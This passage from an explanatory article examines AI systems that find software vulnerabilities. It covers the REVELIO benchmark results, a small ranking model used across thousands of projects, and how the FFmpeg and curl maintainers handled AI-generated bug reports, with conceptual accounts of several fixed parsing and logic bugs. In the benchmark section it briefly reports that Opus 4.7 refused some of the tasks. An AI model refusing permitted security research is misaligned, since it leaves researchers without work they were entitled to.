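Kimi K2 had found the FreeBSD bug in all three of Fort's runs when it received only the function. In this experiment, it received the whole file and missed the bug every time. The two experiments also used different prompts and tools, so the extra code may not be the only reason.

The 54 attempts produced 53 candidate bugs, and more than 40 of them described something other than one of the six known bugs. These aren't necessarily all false alarms, because a large file may contain other real bugs. The low scores also don't show that the models can't find the other four bugs. A model with a 5% chance of finding a bug in each attempt would miss it in all nine attempts 63% of the time. By comparison, Anthropic's researchers made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The Claude result may also come from an old model, since David and Gervais call the model Opus 4.7 but list an identifier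 dated May 2025.

De Wachter and colleagues mention another replication, published in June 2026 under the name clearbluejar, in which open models running on a single consumer graphics card found the FreeBSD bug. The bug was hard to pick out among the false positives until the tester added a step to check whether outside input could reach the suspicious code.

### Cheap suspicions and strict tests

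REVELIO is built to tolerate such false alarms. A cheap model proposes bugs, and a stronger one has to trigger them under a sanitizer. It found 175 bugs in the benchmark on 100 projects, where Hou and colleagues also measured how many of the 100 known bugs each system found and how many of its claims were false.

| System | Known bugs found, of 100 | False claims | Cost per real bug | Total cost |
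|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVELIO | 69 | 0% | $9.10 | about $1,590 |
| Claude Code | 53 | 49% | $16.20 | about $890 |
| Codex | 39 | 60% | $8.96 | about $350 |
| Sorcar | 31 | 28% | $6.27 | about $190 |

The last column is the cost per bug multiplied by the number of real bugs each system found. The systems had similar costs per bug, but REVELIO spent nearly twice as much in total as Claude Code and more than eight times as much as Sorcar. The other systems might have found more bugs with the same budget. Claude Code's results come partly from the older Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.7 refused some of the tasks.

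Applying REVELIO's sanitizer check to Claude Code's results would have removed the 52 false claims but left only 55 real bugs. REVELIO found more real bugs, so it must have proposed more of them, turned more of them into working inputs, or both.

Hou and colleagues told every system which file contained the known bug, because searching all 100 projects in full would have cost too much. They argue that a full search would find the same known bugs, since REVELIO reads files one at a time. But in this experiment REVELIO tested only the five highest-ranked suspected bugs. If a full search had a similar limit for the whole project, a real bug ranked third in its own file could go untested because suspected bugs in other files ranked higher.

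A smaller experiment used Sonnet 4.6 throughout and changed only how much the surrounding software controlled its work. The agent found six bugs when simply asked to find and prove them. A prompt that described REVELIO's two stages raised this to seven, and one that also required a written list of suspicions raised it to 11. REVELIO's own software, which enforces the stages and checks every input, found 14. Total spending stayed between about $100 and $118, so it explains little of the difference.

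This is good evidence that the surrounding system matters, though the sample was small. The share of known bugs found rose from 60% to 80%, a difference of only two bugs if the test had ten, as the round figures suggest. The comparison also can't show which part of REVELIO's software helped most, because several changed together.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain REVELIO's lead. Hou and colleagues also tested the systems on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after all the models were released, and REVELIO again found the most.

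### A parsing bug ten years old

The 19 bugs REVELIO found in heavily fuzzed projects include CVE-2026-42216, a plain parsing bug in OpenEXR, a library for images with a wide range of brightness. OpenEXR files can contain a compressed list of names. Each entry gives the number of characters it shares with the previous name, followed by the remaining characters. For example, after "camera_left", the name "camera_right" is stored as 7 and "right".

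The number takes one byte, or two if the previous name is longer than 255 characters. OpenEXR read these bytes without checking that the entry contained them. If the previous name has 300 characters and the current entry is one byte long, the second byte lies outside the entry.

A fuzzer could trigger this bug, but only with a file that passes several checks and contains a name longer than 255 characters followed by an entry that is too short. Conventional code scanners can spot the unchecked access, but a large project has many similar accesses that are safe. REVELIO's first stage identified the suspicious access, and its second stage wrote a file that passed the checks and triggered a sanitizer report. The bug had been in the library for ten years. OpenEXR's developers confirmed it and fixed every affected release.

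Across the seven projects, REVELIO spent an average of about $12 per project on proposing bugs and $31 on testing to confirm them. The count of 19 excludes 16 null-pointer errors, which Hou and colleagues reported as ordinary bugs because maintainers often don't consider such errors security problems.

### A model that only ranks

De Wachter and colleagues gave the language model an even smaller role when they searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects in late 2026. Their model, Intern-Decision-4B, is a "decision model" with about 4.5 billion parameters. It reads a function and a question, such as whether the code handles untrusted data, and returns a score for each permitted answer instead of writing text. A desktop computer can make about four such decisions a second.

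Simple programs choose the functions that the model sees. Some search a project's history for changes that added a safety check, then look for similar code that lacks the check, which is variant analysis without a language model. Others look for risky patterns, such as input that determines how much data to copy into a fixed-size buffer. Reviewers then read the selected functions in the order ranked by the model's scores.

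The researchers measured the model's ability to recognise vulnerable code by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two vulnerable functions score 0.8 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a vulnerable function with a safe one, and the vulnerable one scores higher in three of them:

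AUC = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5. Intern-Decision-4B had an AUC of 0.73 when the safe functions were unrelated code, but only 0.56 when they were repaired versions of the vulnerable functions. For example, the one-word correction to cJSON's faulty loop lowered the function's score only from 0.307 to 0.294. In 71 comparisons between a vulnerable C or C++ function and its repaired version, the vulnerable one scored higher in 30, lower in 25 and the same in 16.

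The gap between 0.73 and 0.56 suggests that the model mostly picks out the kind of code where memory bugs occur, and barely detects whether the bug is present. A larger decision model with 27 billion parameters scored almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.56.

Such a model can't be used to decide which functions to report. With a cut-off score of 0.5, it caught 15% of vulnerable functions and flagged 6% of safe ones. If 10 of 2,000 functions were vulnerable, it would flag one or two of those 10 and about 119 safe functions.

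To test whether the scores still helped with ordering, De Wachter and colleagues took 75 known vulnerabilities and ran their system on each project as it was just before the fix.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Function was in the code the system examined | 72 |
| Simple programs flagged the function | 29 |
| Function stayed within the limit per project | 18 |
| Model ranked it in the project's top 25 | 16 |
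| Expected in the top 25 with random order | about 11 |

The model's ranking was therefore about 1.4 times as good as chance, a gain of about five vulnerabilities. The simple programs had missed most of the others, so these never reached the model. The programs flagged 18 of the 41 out-of-bounds writes and seven of the 19 out-of-bounds reads, which are common in parsers.

On the lists from the actual search, the model placed 7.5 times as many confirmed bugs in the top 10 as random order would have. De Wachter and colleagues call this an upper bound. Reviewers read the lists in the model's order, so they were less likely to confirm a bug further down, and the comparison used only lists that contained a confirmed bug.

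The search produced 187 confirmed memory-safety findings, 160 of which the researchers rated high or critical under worst-case assumptions. They don't name the projects, so outsiders can't count the parsing bugs. Their early searches concentrated on parsers for files, documents and network messages, but after the first rounds these parsers yielded few findings, most of them minor. Mature, heavily fuzzed code, such as cryptography and font libraries, yielded none. Widely used projects outside OSS-Fuzz were more productive. REVELIO's 19 bugs, by contrast, were all in heavily fuzzed projects.

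### Separating the model from the system

Fort gave different models the same piece of code and never changed the system, so his test can't show whether the system matters more than the model. Heelan's comparison of o3 with two Claude models also varied only the model, and the difference was large. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare ran other frontier models in the same harness as Mythos Preview. Those models found a fair number of the same bugs but often stopped before showing whether the bugs mattered.

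The other experiments changed parts of the system, with varying degrees of control.

| Comparison | What it tests | What else may affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep: whole file or one function | Location | Models were told to find a vulnerability, and there was no repaired code |
| De Wachter and colleagues: model's order or random order | Ranking | Only 18 known vulnerabilities reached this stage |
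| Hou and colleagues: Sonnet 4.6 with prompts or full software | Enforced workflow | File-by-file reading, separate stages and sanitizer checks changed together |
| Hou and colleagues: REVELIO or general agents | Whole systems | Models and total spending also differed |

None of these comparisons tests the same model on the same code with and without the ability to run it, so none isolates the effect of running the code. FuzzingBrain V2 provides better evidence, since it found fewer planted bugs without its tools for examining a running program.

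Verification is the least measured part of the small-model results. In the search of 4,000 projects, stronger coding agents and people checked the ranked functions and determined which bugs were real, but De Wachter and colleagues did not record what this cost. Their search needed no frontier model, but they have not tested whether small models could also do the checking.

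## FFmpeg and curl: what maintainers made of the reports

De Wachter and colleagues confirmed their 187 findings themselves and were still reporting them to maintainers when they published. Many of the figures for AI bug-finding likewise count bugs that only the finder has confirmed. Maintainers then have to decide whether a bug endangers anyone and find somebody to fix it. The developers of FFmpeg and curl have done much of this work in public.

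### A bug in a format from 1995

In 2025 Google's Big Sleep found a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format from the games company LucasArts. FFmpeg's developers said the bug concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of one game, Rebel Assault II.

A Smush file consists of chunks with four-letter labels. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) explains that a STOR chunk makes FFmpeg keep the next picture, and a later FTCH chunk brings it back. For older versions of the format, FFmpeg kept the picture undecoded. To show it at a different position, FFmpeg changed the left and top coordinates in the stored copy, decoded it and then restored the original coordinates. But decoding could free the memory that held the copy, in which case the last step wrote 4 bytes into freed memory. This use-after-free is in parsing code because the faulty function was carrying out an instruction from the file.

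On 21 August 2025, FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer posted a patch, *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, that removed the temporary change of coordinates, and he credited Big Sleep in it. The final fix, in FFmpeg's *LucasArts Smush video decoder*, also carries Manuel Lauss's name and makes the decoder reject FTCH chunks that are not 6 or 12 bytes long.

The argument became public in November, long after the patch. According to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*, FFmpeg's developers called the finding "CVE slop" and told Google, which uses FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, to fund the project or stop burdening its volunteers with bugs found by AI. The developers also objected to a Project Zero policy from July 2025, under which Google announces within a week that it has reported a vulnerability and publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. This gives volunteers a deadline for fixing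 bugs in obscure formats, even if they would rather work on popular ones.

Google argued that the game's age doesn't matter, because any crafted file can reach the decoder. The CVE description Google issued, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), also says that a file can trigger the bug when FFmpeg merely checks whether it is in this format. A website that accepts video uploads could therefore run the faulty code even if none of its users had heard of Rebel Assault II. OSV lists the bug's severity as 8.7 out of 10, or "high".

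Both sides had a point, because they were arguing about different things. Google was right that a format's popularity is a poor guide to its danger, since an attacker chooses which format to use. But that doesn't settle who should fix the bug, or whether FFmpeg should enable such decoders by default. A benchmark would have counted the bug as one success without addressing either question.

Anthropic's 2026 reports on FFmpeg better addressed the volunteers' complaint because at least some included a proposed fix. A good patch saves a maintainer from writing one, though someone still has to review it. FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the reported bugs in version 8.1.

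### The lists of autumn 2025

curl handles 28 kinds of web address, from HTTP to Telnet, in about 180,000 lines of C. It has to parse addresses, server replies, cookies and certificates. Its developers started paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, as Stenberg recalled in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In just over six years they received almost 600, and by the end of that time three or four a week, for a security team of seven, according to Stenberg. During 2025 a growing number were what he called "AI slop", long and confident descriptions of vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

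On 11 August 2025, curl received a report from Big Sleep that became CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg wrote that it was the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem correctly.

In September the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with ZeroPath, a commercial AI code analyser. Rogers wrote in *Retrospective* that he chose curl for his tests because its maintainers were known for denouncing AI slop. He later sent lists of 47 and 158 more, and Fort of AISLE sent about 20, which brought the total to over 400.

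The maintainers made about 50 fixes from the first list, or roughly a quarter of its entries. The rest included some false positives, but also many minor problems that the maintainers didn't think worth fixing or didn't quite agree with, so the share fixed doesn't measure the list's accuracy. ZeroPath later claimed about 170 fixed bugs. By May 2026, AI tools, mainly those of AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. Stenberg estimated in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that "probably a dozen or more" of the findings had become CVEs. A dozen would be one CVE for every 17 to 25 fixes.

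### What the analysers noticed in protocol code

Stenberg published several of the findings, and they show an understanding of protocols that ordinary code analysers lack. In Telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, the byte 255 marks the start of a command. A program sending 255 as data has to send it twice, so the bytes 65, 255, 66 become 65, 255, 255, 66. curl's code for writing messages didn't double the byte in some values supplied by the user, so the server's parser would have read 255, 66 as the start of a command.

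Another finding concerned TFTP, a simple protocol that sends a file in numbered blocks. Once a transfer has started, the receiver should ignore packets from any other address. curl instead adopted the sender's address from each packet, so it could accept a block from the wrong machine. In the third example, curl correctly rejected any login message that was not exactly 4 bytes long, but did not free the message's memory first. That leak had been in the code for over a decade.

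The first two are logic bugs, which AddressSanitizer would not have reported. A leak-detecting sanitizer could have caught the third, but only if a test had sent a message of the wrong length.

Stenberg thinks the AI tools found so much partly because they don't need to compile the program. Developers can build curl in many combinations for different systems and encryption libraries, and a conventional analyser examines only the combination it is given. The AI tools read all the source files, including code that hardly any analyser had checked before. They also compare code with its comments, but an outdated comment can mislead them.

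### The reports of 2026

curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. In a statement quoted by LWN, Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans and a wish "to poke holes rather than to help". Two weeks later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, his weekly email, he wrote that fewer reports were arriving but that some were still slop.

According to Stenberg, slop stopped being a problem in March, and by late April 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use. The cause of the improvement can't be determined from the record, because the payments ended, the reporting platform changed and better models arrived all within a few months.

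By late May, curl was also receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. According to Stenberg, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year by November. If the April rate held all year, those 81 would correspond to slightly more than 500 reports.

Only 14 of the 81 (17%) came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. A system could therefore do well on sanitizer-based tests such as CyberGym and still miss most of what curl's maintainers counted as vulnerabilities in 2026. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in curl* (2026), a bulletin on the April release, gives typical examples, such as curl reusing an existing connection even though the new transfer required encryption.

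curl is a single project, and an unusually well-tested one. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 others, including Wireshark, libtiff and wolfSSL, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. SQLite's developers, on the other hand, were still marking CVEs as apparent hallucinations in 2026.

### Two scans with Anthropic's tools

In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a Claude Mythos Preview scan that someone else had run for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one automated email. The table shows the verdicts Stenberg published.

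| Scan | Vulnerabilities claimed | Vulnerabilities confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Not a bug, or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The maintainers rated all six confirmed vulnerabilities as low severity. Of the 45 findings in November, 41 (91%) described a real problem, close to the 94.2% that outside firms had confirmed on Anthropic's dashboard. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, so a high confirmation rate can go together with few security problems. The change proposed in one finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

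The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from April, because curl's maintainers had since raised their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. The senders also differed, as some people check a finding and explain it in their own words while others forward whatever the model wrote.

The Mythos report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives, but no memory-safety vulnerabilities. It attributed their absence to curl's defences. For example, curl's function for reading numbers requires a maximum value on every call, and curl's buffers have size limits. Such rules prevent many of the mistakes found in other parsers.

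Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. One scan is weak evidence for that conclusion. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, and the scan confirmed suspected bugs only by rereading the source code, whereas Anthropic's researchers had the model run the program.

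Four months later Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used OSS Scanner to find a curl vulnerability that the maintainers rated high severity, the first such rating since 2023. After certain failed uploads over HTTP/2, curl kept a pointer to a transfer that the application had already freed. The fault was in how curl keeps track of transfers, not in a parser. Stenberg praised the report.

### Dots in hostnames

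Some of the curl bugs fixed in June 2026 involved a dot at the end of a hostname, as in `example.com.`, which is legal but rare. These are clearer examples of logic bugs in parsing than the certificate bugs in Botan and wolfSSL.

A website at `example.co.uk` may set cookies for its own name but not for all of `co.uk`, which thousands of other sites share. curl checks this against a public list of shared endings. If the website used the name `example.co.uk.` and asked for a cookie for `co.uk.`, the extra dot stopped the check from recognising the ending, and curl accepted the cookie. This became CVE-2026-8924. In a related bug, curl treated the numerical address `192.168.0.1.` as a name and applied the wrong rule for certificates. curl now removes the dot when it parses the address. Stenberg doesn't say who found these bugs or whether they used AI, though by then AI was involved in almost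 all reports.

curl's maintainers fixed one reported bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE for it. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`, and curl also accepted it for `.example.com`, which the specification forbids. DNS doesn't allow a leading dot, so to exploit the bug, someone would first have to add that name to the user's own computer. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons three times and sided with the maintainers in June 2026.

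The report accurately described a real bug, but the maintainers thought the conditions for triggering it were too unlikely. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Stenberg explained that they rate problems by looking only at curl, because they can't know how people use it. They also consider the work a CVE creates, since curl has some thirty billion installations and each announcement makes security teams around the world check and update their software. They rejected three claims in the Mythos report because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. OSTIF's reviewers had encountered the same problem with Apache POI.

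### The work that follows a report

For each report, Stenberg verifies the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug first appeared and drafts a public advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), he described the reports curl had received since March as "high quality chaos". A maintainer can dismiss an invented vulnerability, but an accurate report of a minor bug takes longer because somebody has to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and then fix it. In his email of 11 April, Stenberg described a typical week, with seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability.

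AI has made it easier to write a program that reproduces a bug, which reporters used to find hard, and reports now often include one. But the reports run to hundreds of lines and are repetitive. Some patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, though more often a maintainer had to write the fix. When Stenberg published his verdicts, 11 of the reported bugs were still pending.

Duplicate reports add to the load, and published fixes prompt more reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, many researchers give the fixes to their models and search for similar mistakes. The maintainers then receive the results of this variant analysis from many people at once.

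The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. No emergency occurred, but the reports kept coming afterwards. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will help assess and fix them. This gives attackers earlier notice of minor bugs, a risk the team accepted because it could no longer keep up. Stenberg also wrote that curl might leave Anthropic's scanning programme if the programme's findings remained as trivial as the first batch.
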